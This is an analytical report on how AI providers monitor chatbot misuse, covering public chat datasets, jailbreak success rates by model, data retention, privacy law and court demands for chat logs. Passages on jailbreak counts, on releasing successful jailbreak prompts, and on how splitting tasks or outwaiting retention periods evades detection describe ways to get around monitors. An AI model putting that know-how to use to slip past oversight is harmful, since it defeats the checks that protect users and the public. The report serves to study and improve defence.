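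Providers have some reason to keep their notices vague. A click-fraud operator would learn from a detailed notice how many clicks trigger detection, and someone planning violence could respond to an early warning by destroying evidence or acting sooner. These reasons are weaker once the investigation is over. A provider could then at least identify the conversation and the rule it broke, without revealing how the monitor found it.

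Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bans are mistakes, but only 10 of those users appeal and eight win. The provider could report that it reversed 0.8% of its bans, although 5% were wrong. Many of the wrongly banned users who didn't appeal might have opened a new account or moved to a competitor. To measure the error rate, the provider would need to give a random sample of bans to reviewers who did not know the original decision.

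A provider can restore an account in minutes, but an appeal after a police report comes too late because the provider cannot remove a name from a police file or undo an arrest. A second, independent reviewer therefore needs to check the case before the provider contacts the police, unless the danger is so immediate that someone could die during the delay. Anthropic had plenty of time for such a review in the August case, since more than three days passed between the message and the report.

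## Public chat datasets and the research built on them

Researchers who don't work for a provider have mostly relied on public datasets of real conversations. The best-known datasets date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were far weaker, but researchers were still using one of them, WildChat, in 2026.

### How the early datasets came about

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of one million conversations from a free website run by LMSYS, a research group. Between April and August 2023, visitors could chat there with 25 models, including GPT-4 and Claude. They didn't have to register, but they had to accept terms that let the team publish what they wrote. The team counted 210,479 users by IP address, so a person with two addresses counts twice and a whole office might count once.

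The team tried to remove conversations containing details that could identify someone. It kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them, and attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool to every message.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built WildChat by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, through a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In return, users signed an agreement that explained how the researchers would collect, use and share their conversations. The first release, in 2024, contained one million conversations. The researchers used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to remove personal details, replaced each IP address with a hash, and published the user's country.

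According to *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), the documentation for a later release, the dataset has grown to 4,743,336 conversations. In August 2025, the maintainers withdrew another 60,854 that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as sexual content involving minors. The full version still contains other toxic text, and researchers can get access only by explaining in detail why they need it. A version without the toxic conversations is open to everyone. Users can ask the maintainers to delete their conversations, but they must supply an identifier that they first have to find in the dataset. Deletion doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

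ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share online. One version has about 94,000. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) describes these users as having opted to share, but also criticises the dataset's lack of user consent. These descriptions can both be true, because someone who publishes a conversation to show a friend has agreed to let people read it, but not necessarily to let developers train a model on it. Developers used ShareGPT conversations to train Vicuna, the most heavily used model on the LMSYS site.

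### What the toxicity and jailbreak counts measure

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the LMSYS conversations, or about 5%. It flagged sexual content in 33,968 of these, harassment in 21,167 and violence in 9,499. Zheng and colleagues expected the true number of harmful conversations to be higher, because they found many that the tool had missed.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset, allows a comparison by message. It contains 142,808 conversations that people published through the share links of five chatbots. The percentages below all come from OpenAI's moderation tool.

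| Dataset | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

These figures depend heavily on the detector. In ShareChat, OpenAI's tool flagged replies slightly more often than user messages, but Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of replies.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of misuse, because both detectors would miss a phisher's polite password-reset email and might flag an erotic story written for private reading.

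The jailbreak counts have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation an "attempt" if the moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages, and a "success" if it flagged any of the model's replies. The last column below shows successes divided by attempts.

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85 |
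| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6 |

Models with safety training clearly produced less flagged text. The numbers of attempts are harder to interpret. About 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B count as attempts, compared with 3% for the smaller Vicuna, the site's default. The counts include duplicates, so a few persistent users or automated scripts probably account for much of that gap.

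To compare models more fairly, Zheng and colleagues chose 50 jailbreak conversations, five from each of ten models, and tried the prompts on several models. The success rate ranged from 16% for Llama-2 to 74% for Alpaca, and was 34% for GPT-4. With only 50 prompts, the GPT-4 figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Personal disclosures in WildChat

Mireshghallah and colleagues studied how much private information people reveal to a chatbot when they have agreed to have their conversations published. They took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with at most one per hashed IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. GPT-4 labeled the conversations by task and by sensitive topic. The researchers checked 20 examples of each label and dropped the labels that were right less than 70% of the time. Average accuracy was 89% for tasks and 87% for the remaining topics. They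 also ran a commercial Microsoft tool that detects names, addresses, account numbers and similar details.

The tool found such details in more than 70% of the queries, although the WildChat team had already removed what Presidio could find. Presidio relies on rules and often misses details in an unusual format. What remained included a passport number and working credentials for online services. The share of queries that exposed a real person is lower than 70%, because the tool also counted the names of fictional characters and sometimes mistook program code for web addresses.

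The paper reports that personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People may paste in a whole letter or program without thinking about the names in it. These percentages are hard to reconcile with an overall figure above 70%, unless they count fewer kinds of detail. The ranking of tasks is therefore probably more useful than the exact values.

Nearly 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic that a search for names and numbers would not catch. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for small doses. Others wrote about their parents' divorce or described sexual preferences through a story. Removing names from such text does not remove the sensitive content, and it may not hide who wrote it. Any colleague who reads a message about a negotiation at a small company can work out who the author is.

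Hashing IP addresses has a different weakness. The same address always produces the same hash, so anyone can collect all the conversations that came from it. The maintainers' documentation notes that the hash and the browser details together may help link conversations from the same user. If someone asks for help with a CV on Monday and asks about steroids from the same address on Thursday, and Presidio misses the name on the CV, the hash links that name to the question about steroids.

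Mireshghallah and colleagues told the WildChat maintainers about the sensitive examples before publishing.

### What misuse researchers gain

These datasets are most useful for their ordinary conversations. A monitor needs a very low false positive rate, and measuring one takes a lot of harmless text. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Isak and Dressman's test of Magnet seems to have included 168 harmless scenarios, so even a perfect result could only show that the rate was below about 1.8%. A perfect result on a million harmless conversations could show that it was below 0.0003%.

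This works only if the conversations really are harmless. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, and one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless conversations is actually misuse. The monitor would flag about 0.1% of the dataset. Most of those flags would be correct, but the researcher would count them all as false positives and overestimate the false positive rate tenfold.

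The datasets also contain real attempts at abuse, which are more varied than those a researcher would invent. Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, along with harmless ones, to train a small Vicuna model as a moderator. On 110 difficult messages, its F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.36, but the comparison was unfair because the team had picked messages that the tool's previous version failed to flag.

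LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) describes a moderation benchmark built from conversations on the same website and labelled by four researchers. The benchmark covers only English and only the first exchange of each conversation, so it cannot test whether a monitor detects harm that develops over several exchanges.

A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), exists partly to test monitors on recent traffic. It holds 244,484 publicly shared conversations from nine chatbots, including toxic replies, and its maintainers add more every week. They screened the conversations in two stages and flagged 6.15% of them. To check the cheaper first-stage model, they ran the stronger second-stage model on 2,000 conversations the first had rejected, and it flagged one. This suggests that the first stage missed about 76 of roughly 15,000 cases, though the check measures only agreement between the two models. Providers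 rarely publish such checks.

The stronger model labelled 12,564 of the 14,998 flagged conversations as misinformation and only 483 as involving cyber misuse, so most of them would not interest a fraud investigator.

### Where the datasets mislead

The people in these datasets are not typical users. Zheng and colleagues believe most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations in WildChat involved fiction, much of it from heavy users. Some of these users asked for variations of one story for months. Tuning a monitor on this text would expose it to a lot of fictional violence and relatively little office work.

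Free, anonymous access may also attract people who want to hide what they are doing. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some users chose WildChat so that OpenAI could not ban their own IP addresses for forbidden requests. This would give the dataset a higher share of attempted abuse than ordinary traffic, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how common misuse is.

Datasets of shared conversations probably underrepresent misuse such as scams, because people publish what they find funny, impressive or outrageous, and a scammer has no reason to publish the evidence. Yan and colleagues argue that their dataset of shared conversations avoids a bias in WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would read their messages. That is an advantage, but users chose afterwards which conversations to publish, which introduces another bias that may be just as large.

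Comparing datasets doesn't solve the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, used both WildChat and ShareChat. It cautions that any contrast between them reflects a mix of differences in collection, geography and model versions.

The datasets also lack much of the evidence that providers use. WildChat has no payment card data or account histories, so researchers can barely study how to link accounts. It also covers older models. The latest release ends in July 2025 and consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4o and earlier or smaller models. A jailbreak prompt that worked on GPT-3.5 may fail on a current model, and people now ask agents to do things that no chatbot could do in 2023.

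### Whether to release harmful prompts

Developers need examples of real attacks to train a monitor, but the same examples can help an attacker. The LMSYS data is especially informative because each conversation includes the model's name and reply, so a reader can tell which attempts worked. Someone could copy the successful ones or train a model to write more like them. Ai2 studies jailbreak tactics to find and fix weaknesses in models, and an attacker could use the same method to find weaknesses to exploit.

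The main argument for releasing these prompts is that attackers already have them. Members of the public wrote the prompts, and providers can train new models to resist them. Keeping them secret would mostly hurt small developers and academics, who have no logs of their own. The argument is convincing for insults, erotica and other common material.

That argument is less convincing for prompts that work on many models. Of the 50 prompts in the LMSYS test, 17 worked on GPT-4, but at most five of the 50 came from conversations with it, so at least 12 of the 17 came from conversations with other models. An old prompt may likewise give an attacker a useful starting point against a new model. Replies can be more dangerous than prompts, because a reader learns little from a request for a weapon recipe, but a correct answer could do harm for as long as the dataset exists.

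Some dataset maintainers now restrict access. WildChat's maintainers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes", and *sharetrawl*'s approve each applicant by hand and forbid redistribution. These checks deter casual misuse, but one dishonest applicant could leak the whole dataset. It would be safer to leave the most dangerous replies out of even the restricted version and publish only their labels, since developers can often train a monitor on the requests without the replies.

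### Public agent transcripts and consent

By 2026, researchers had also published large collections of agent transcripts. Almost all record programmers at work, and what the programmers agreed to varies widely from one collection to another.

| Dataset | Sessions | How the transcripts became available |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 | Developers turned on a logging tool and put the logs in public repositories |
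| SpecStory files | 14,789 | Researchers found exported chat histories in public repositories |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 | GitHub displays the logs of its cloud agents on public repositories |
| TraceLab | About 4,300 | Researchers recorded their own work |
| ACT-2.5B | 26,999, of which 183 are public so far | Contributors authorised public release |

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) included only developers who had opted in to public logging and whose software licences allow redistribution, and removed names, contact details and credentials from the text. Stanford's ethics board judged the study exempt from full review. Other researchers have used the transcripts as a baseline of harmless activity to set thresholds for agent monitors.

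Opt-in datasets have clearer consent but narrower samples. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) filtered an earlier version of SWE-chat down to 716 sessions and found that about 31% would come from a single repository, owned by the maker of the logging tool. A monitor that worked well on that sample might mainly have learned one team's habits.

For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected agent logs without asking developers for them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, shows every log from its cloud agents on a public project's page. The researchers downloaded logs from 40,565 projects, partly through an undocumented interface, and point out that GitHub's policies allow people to collect public data. Their dataset includes failed sessions, which developers may leave out when they choose what to publish.

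The researchers removed developers' names, email addresses and biographies from the user records but kept usernames, and the logs still contain prompts, reasoning and tool results. Many developers use the same username everywhere, so removing the other details gives them little anonymity. A developer who works in public has accepted that others can read the log, but may not expect to find it in a permanent, searchable file with 75 million other entries.

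The SpecStory files raise a similar doubt, because SpecStory saves chat histories in a folder inside the project, and some developers may have uploaded it with the rest of the project without noticing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes how researchers collected the files with GitHub's code search.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of their own use of coding agents in *TraceLab*. According to Richards and colleagues, the TraceLab team removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release. This protects privacy well, but misuse researchers could learn little from the records beyond timing and volume.

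*ACT 2.5B* has the most specific consent. Contributors confirmed that they were adults and accepted an authorisation that lists public release as a permitted use. But consent did not make the transcripts safe to publish. After redacting credentials and contact details, the maintainers withheld 17 of the 200 sessions sampled for a preview, 15 because of embedded images and two after a scan for identifiers. If the same share of the full dataset needed withholding, that would be about 2,300 sessions.

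Individuals can also publish their own transcripts. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a tool that removes usernames and secrets on the developer's own machine, shows what it removed and sends nothing until the developer confirms. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) invites people to upload session files exactly as the agent saved them. This is convenient, but the files may contain passwords or messages from a colleague who hasn't agreed to share them.

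Agent transcripts can also expose a person's habits. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a program that uses recorded sessions to simulate how a particular developer writes to an agent. The paper warns that someone could use such a simulation to imitate the developer without consent. In their user study, the researchers deleted participants' sessions and style profiles after generating the simulations.

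None of these datasets contains many real examples of agent misuse. People planning an attack are unlikely to turn on a tool that publishes their transcripts, so researchers have plenty of harmless coding sessions but must generate most of the attack examples.

### Studying private logs without releasing them

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study its usage logs without reading any conversations. It worked with a group at Stanford that studies language and society, a group at Oxford that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic used Clio to answer them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

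The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's behaviour to users' reactions. For example, users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, though this does not show which caused which. METR's preliminary results on Claude Code suggest that newer models save programmers more time. That finding relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, which correlated with real completion times from an earlier study.

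None of the research groups set out to study misuse, but some clusters contained it. Anthropic passed the aggregated data on these clusters to its safety staff. It gave the researchers most of the descriptions, including those of what people had tried to do, but withheld those that explained how people had got around its safeguards.

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
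|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one entire question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

In the pilot, nobody could read the Claude conversations to check the answers, so the groups first tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative writing. A monitor tuned on WildChat could fail in the same way when used on other traffic.

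The agreements protected the researchers' independence by limiting Anthropic's review to privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break the company's rules. Anthropic could not block a finding because it was embarrassing. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method. It also released the aggregated data, so others can check the groups' conclusions against the same clusters.

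Anthropic still limited participation to groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and had the final say on which data to share. The samples included only people on consumer plans, and for Claude Code only those who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A researcher checking the company's claims about misuse would therefore have had no data from API or business customers, and no access to the clusters describing how users had defeated its safeguards.

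## Consent, retention and access to stored conversations

Many people in the public datasets agreed in some form to let strangers read their conversations, but most chatbot users have agreed only to a provider's terms. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, a person forms a contract by confirming that they accept the terms or just by using the service.

### Permission to train, to study and to check for misuse

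A provider can use a stored conversation to train new models, to study how people use its product, or to look for misuse. Users have the most control over training, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let consumers turn off.

Users have less control over whether their chats are used for research. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user's settings do not stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* likewise lets the company use conversations for research once it has removed identifying details.

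Users cannot opt out of checks for misuse. Even when Gemini's main privacy setting, Keep Activity, is off, Google uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. This is reasonable, because people planning fraud would be especially likely to opt out.

Rating a reply can undo part of a user's choice. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats and can keep what it reviews for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

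### Retention periods and deleted chats

The table compares consumer products, using the same Google and Anthropic pages, OpenAI's privacy policy and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it |
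| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Not used for training | 72 hours |
| Copy used for training | No stated limit once de-identified | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years if reviewed |
| Chat that breaks the rules | No stated limit | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Longer if needed to prevent fraud or abuse |

Deleting a chat therefore removes less than a user might expect. In ChatGPT, a file saved separately from the conversation also remains until the user deletes the file.

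Anthropic's two-year retention period applies when its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, so false alerts could keep many conversations that broke no rules in storage. The scores from these systems can also be kept five years longer than the text, leaving a wrongly suspected user without the conversation as evidence.

### Business customers and zero data retention

Anthropic deletes API traffic within 30 days by default, but it applies the same two-year and seven-year periods to flagged business chats, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?* In a company workspace, the employer usually decides how long to keep conversations, and staff may not know the retention period. Google warns people with work or school accounts that they may be unable to see it.

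Zero data retention agreements have exceptions too. Under them, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and replies for 30 days. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic also let only a small group of approved reviewers read flagged conversations, blocked copying and downloading in their software, and recorded each time they opened a conversation in a tamper-proof log. These are sensible protections against curious or dishonest staff, but they don't prevent a court from ordering Anthropic to hand over stored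 conversations.

Banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using the models on these terms, and Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period. Anthropic offers zero data retention only to eligible customers, for their internal applications, until the new system is ready, and it can withdraw the offer at any time. The headline of Willing's article therefore overstates the change.

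### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. OpenAI and Google list their legal bases by purpose.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | Contract | Contract |
| Training models | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Checking for misuse | Legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
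| Personalised advertising | Consent | Chats not used for advertising |

Neither company relies on consent to check for misuse. "Legitimate interests" means the company has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and has weighed that aim against the rights of the people concerned. Fortune (2024) calls this the vaguest basis the law allows. This basis fits fraud detection better than training, because catching fraud benefits users as well as the company.

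People in Europe can object to processing done on this basis, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Investigating a phishing campaign is probably such a reason, but a provider would find it harder to justify keeping an innocent person's chats two years after a mistaken alert.

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A company may process this data only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent, and "legitimate interests" does not qualify. OpenAI's table of legal bases has no separate entry for sensitive data, although people often tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships. Monitoring makes the problem worse, because a classifier that looks for suicidal or violent messages creates a new record about someone's mental state.

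Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. A provider that wants to keep every conversation for a year to catch divided tasks should have to show that a month would not be enough. The law does not set a retention period, and a company that can't give one may instead publish the criteria it uses to decide. OpenAI can therefore keep data from banned accounts without stating a time limit.

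The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. OpenAI includes the same monitoring clause in its US policy, but it tells users that they "may have" certain rights depending on where they live, and it doesn't list the right to object. Some states have their own privacy laws. In other states, users depend largely on the company's promises, which regulators can enforce.

### When the chatbot is a diary

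The woman arrested in Florida told investigators that she used AI like a diary. Someone who writes that way has accepted terms that allow monitoring, but it is hard to call this meaningful consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given. Users cannot refuse the monitoring and still use the chatbot, and few people writing about a divorce remember a privacy policy they accepted months earlier.

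Google gives the plainest warning, telling people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. But the same notice describes features that draw on a user's email, photos and past conversations, and anyone who followed the warning strictly would have little use for those features.

Users may also misunderstand what they have accepted. When people learned in 2025 that OpenAI was preserving deleted chats for a lawsuit, one astonished post drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat. A few angry posts can't show what most users believed, but they suggest that some expected deleted chats to be erased, even though OpenAI's terms had made exceptions for legal obligations.

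Consent is probably the wrong justification for misuse checks. Banks look for fraud without letting customers opt out, and most customers benefit. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary is protected by limits on what the provider looks for, who can read the results and how long they are kept. A short notice when someone starts writing about something private would also help more than a long policy they saw once.

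A chatbot's privacy policy can weaken users' position in court, even though most users never read it closely. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked Claude about possible defence strategies. According to a briefing from the US attorneys general's association, NAAG (2026), one of the judge's reasons was that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose consumer chats in legal disputes and to train on them unless users opt out.

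### People who never agreed

In October 2024, a 14-year-old boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The boy was suing several social media companies, and their lawyers put his chats into the court record. This also made public the words of his father, who had not taken part in the chats.

Logs regularly include information about people other than the user. A user may paste in a colleague's message or describe a friend's illness. OpenAI also lets users connect their phone's address book, and it uploads the details of contacts who have never used its services. If one of those contacts later signs up, OpenAI tells the user.

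Agents collect much more data. Suppose Maria emails a friend about her miscarriage, and the friend asks an agent to summarise the week's messages. The agent opens the email, and the full text enters the transcript as a tool result. If the friend later deletes the email at Maria's request, the copy in the transcript remains. Disconnecting the email account doesn't remove the copy either, because OpenAI stores data from connected apps with the conversation until the user deletes it.

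Google relies on legitimate interests to process the details of people like Maria. The GDPR exempts the friend, who is using the email for purely personal purposes, but not the provider. Maria can in principle ask the provider for her data or object to its use, but she doesn't know the transcript exists, and the law excuses a company from notifying people when that would take disproportionate effort. Even if she asked, the provider might have to search millions of private conversations for her name, which would intrude on other people's privacy.

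A provider could reduce the problem by deleting tool results sooner than prompts, but investigators may need those results to trace a planted instruction. Keeping the results for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise, because most people whose agent has leaked their files will want an investigation soon.

### How conversations reach police and courts

The Washington Post searched public records and local news for court cases that cited chatbot logs and found 12 in two years. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, note that police and litigants don't have to present all the evidence they collect, so the full number is probably higher.

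Several of these conversations came from the user's own devices. Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars. He let them search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. Americans can generally refuse such a search unless police have a warrant, but Michael Price, a lawyer at a national defence lawyers' association, told the Post that most people consent. Shorter retention on OpenAI's servers would not have helped Schaefer, because his chats were still in the app.

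In civil cases, each side can ask the other for relevant records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A tyre salesman in Michigan, whose former employer was suing him, had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer found the question after the salesman's lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices. The judge treated the salesman's conduct as compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

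Police can also request data from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. These figures exclude threats that companies report to the police on their own initiative.

Courts have not settled whether any of these conversations deserve legal protection. On the day of the first Heppner ruling, a Michigan federal court reached the opposite result for a woman who had used ChatGPT in her own employment lawsuit. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* notes that the court protected her queries and the replies, and that she had no lawyer. Both rulings could be right, because Heppner had lawyers and they had not asked him to consult Claude.

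OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants conversations with AI to be protected like those between patients and doctors. This would help people who use chatbots for advice, and it would help OpenAI resist demands for its logs. But it would not by itself stop the company from reading conversations to look for misuse.

#### The New York Times case

The largest known demand for chat logs came from a copyright dispute unrelated to users' conduct. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work or competed with it.

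In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists consumers, Team plan users and most API customers as affected. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI says its education plan was also exempt. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

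OpenAI's obligation to keep deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company announced that it would still hold some data from April to September that year because the Times continued to demand it. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted that month were still within the 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

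The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample of conversations, first asking for 120 million and then accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations in it that a keyword search had linked to the plaintiffs' work. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the full sample on 5 January 2026. Conversations without copied articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT was replacing the originals.

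Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found them adequately protected by the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the plaintiffs could use the logs. He also distinguished chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. They had, but to get an answer. WildChat also showed that removing identifying details does not fully protect users.

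Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sampled conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024. They all predate the preservation order, so most were probably already in storage. Whether a user's conversations can end up in such a sample therefore depends more on how much the provider normally keeps than on how often courts issue preservation orders.

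In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. They also claimed that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they were unusable, and that it already held about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own analysis, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*.

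OpenAI has angered users by keeping chats they had deleted, and plaintiffs by deleting chats. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### What a longer memory costs

Anthropic argues that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. A simple model shows how much longer storage helps. Suppose a detector raises an alert when it finds k parts of a harmful task in the same log, and an attacker leaves g days between parts. A provider that keeps conversations for T days will hold all k parts at once only if:

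(k − 1) × g ≤ T

If three parts are enough for an alert, a provider that keeps records for 30 days will catch someone who leaves up to 15 days between parts. The last column is calculated for a provider that handles 10 million conversations a day.

| Retention | Longest gap that still leads to an alert | Conversations in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 300 million |
| 180 days | 90 days | 1.8 billion |
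| 540 days | 270 days | 5.4 billion |

Extending retention from 30 days to 540 makes an attacker who waits for logs to be deleted wait 18 times as long. It also gives a thief or a litigant 18 times as many conversations to take, nearly all of them from innocent people. Many attackers will not wait, because software flaws get fixed and stolen passwords expire. A 30-day window would have covered the extortion group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks.

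User deletion further weakens the case for long retention. Consumer chats can stay in an account for years, but an attacker who deletes each chat right after finishing it can limit how long the provider keeps it to about 30 days. A long archive then consists mostly of conversations from people who had no reason to delete them.

Keeping flagged chats for longer doesn't solve this, because the parts of a well-divided task may never be flagged. Keeping only a record of the parts, as Magnet could, would expose less if the data were stolen, but would leave reviewers with nothing to check. On this evidence, keeping full records for about a month is easier to justify than keeping them for a year, with longer storage for cases that a person has reviewed and confirmed.

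### Assistants that the provider cannot read

A messaging app can encrypt a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. A chatbot conversation is harder to protect because the model has to process the text. One solution is to run a small model on the user's device, and another is to run a larger model inside sealed hardware on a server. In the second case, the user's device first checks a signed statement of which software the server is running, then encrypts the prompt with a key that works only inside that hardware. The model writes its reply there, and the system erases the text. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, broadly works this way.

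OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is a third design, in which automated systems can read text stored under the customer's control, but OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

Some detection methods survive these changes better than others.

| Method | If the provider's staff cannot read chats |
|---|---|
| Classifier or probe during the reply | Works if it runs inside the protected system |
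| Linking accounts by payment card, timing or volume | Works, because it uses metadata |
| Comparing one user's sessions | Works only if software can unlock the stored history |
| Grouping conversations from many accounts | Difficult when each customer has a separate key |
| Reading the conversation behind an alert | Requires the user or customer to share it |

A provider could still notice thousands of accounts that share payment cards and send hundreds of requests a day. It would have much more trouble detecting the keyword spammers that Clio found.

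The greatest loss is human review, because staff who saw only a category and a severity score could not tell the few real alerts from the many false ones. The provider could block the reply automatically, which does limited damage if the alert is wrong, but it would have little basis for a ban and even less for a police report.

Businesses that keep their own logs have to do this checking themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank's security team may well recognise an employee's normal work better than Anthropic's would. But if the customer is a front for criminals, the criminals receive the detailed alert and can learn from it which requests to reword.

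With a consumer assistant, the suspect may be the only person who can open the conversation. An innocent user could share it to appeal a ban, and the protected system could sign each transcript so the provider would know nobody had edited it. A guilty user would decline, but the provider could not treat every refusal as an admission, because an innocent person may also prefer losing an account to showing a stranger what they wrote.

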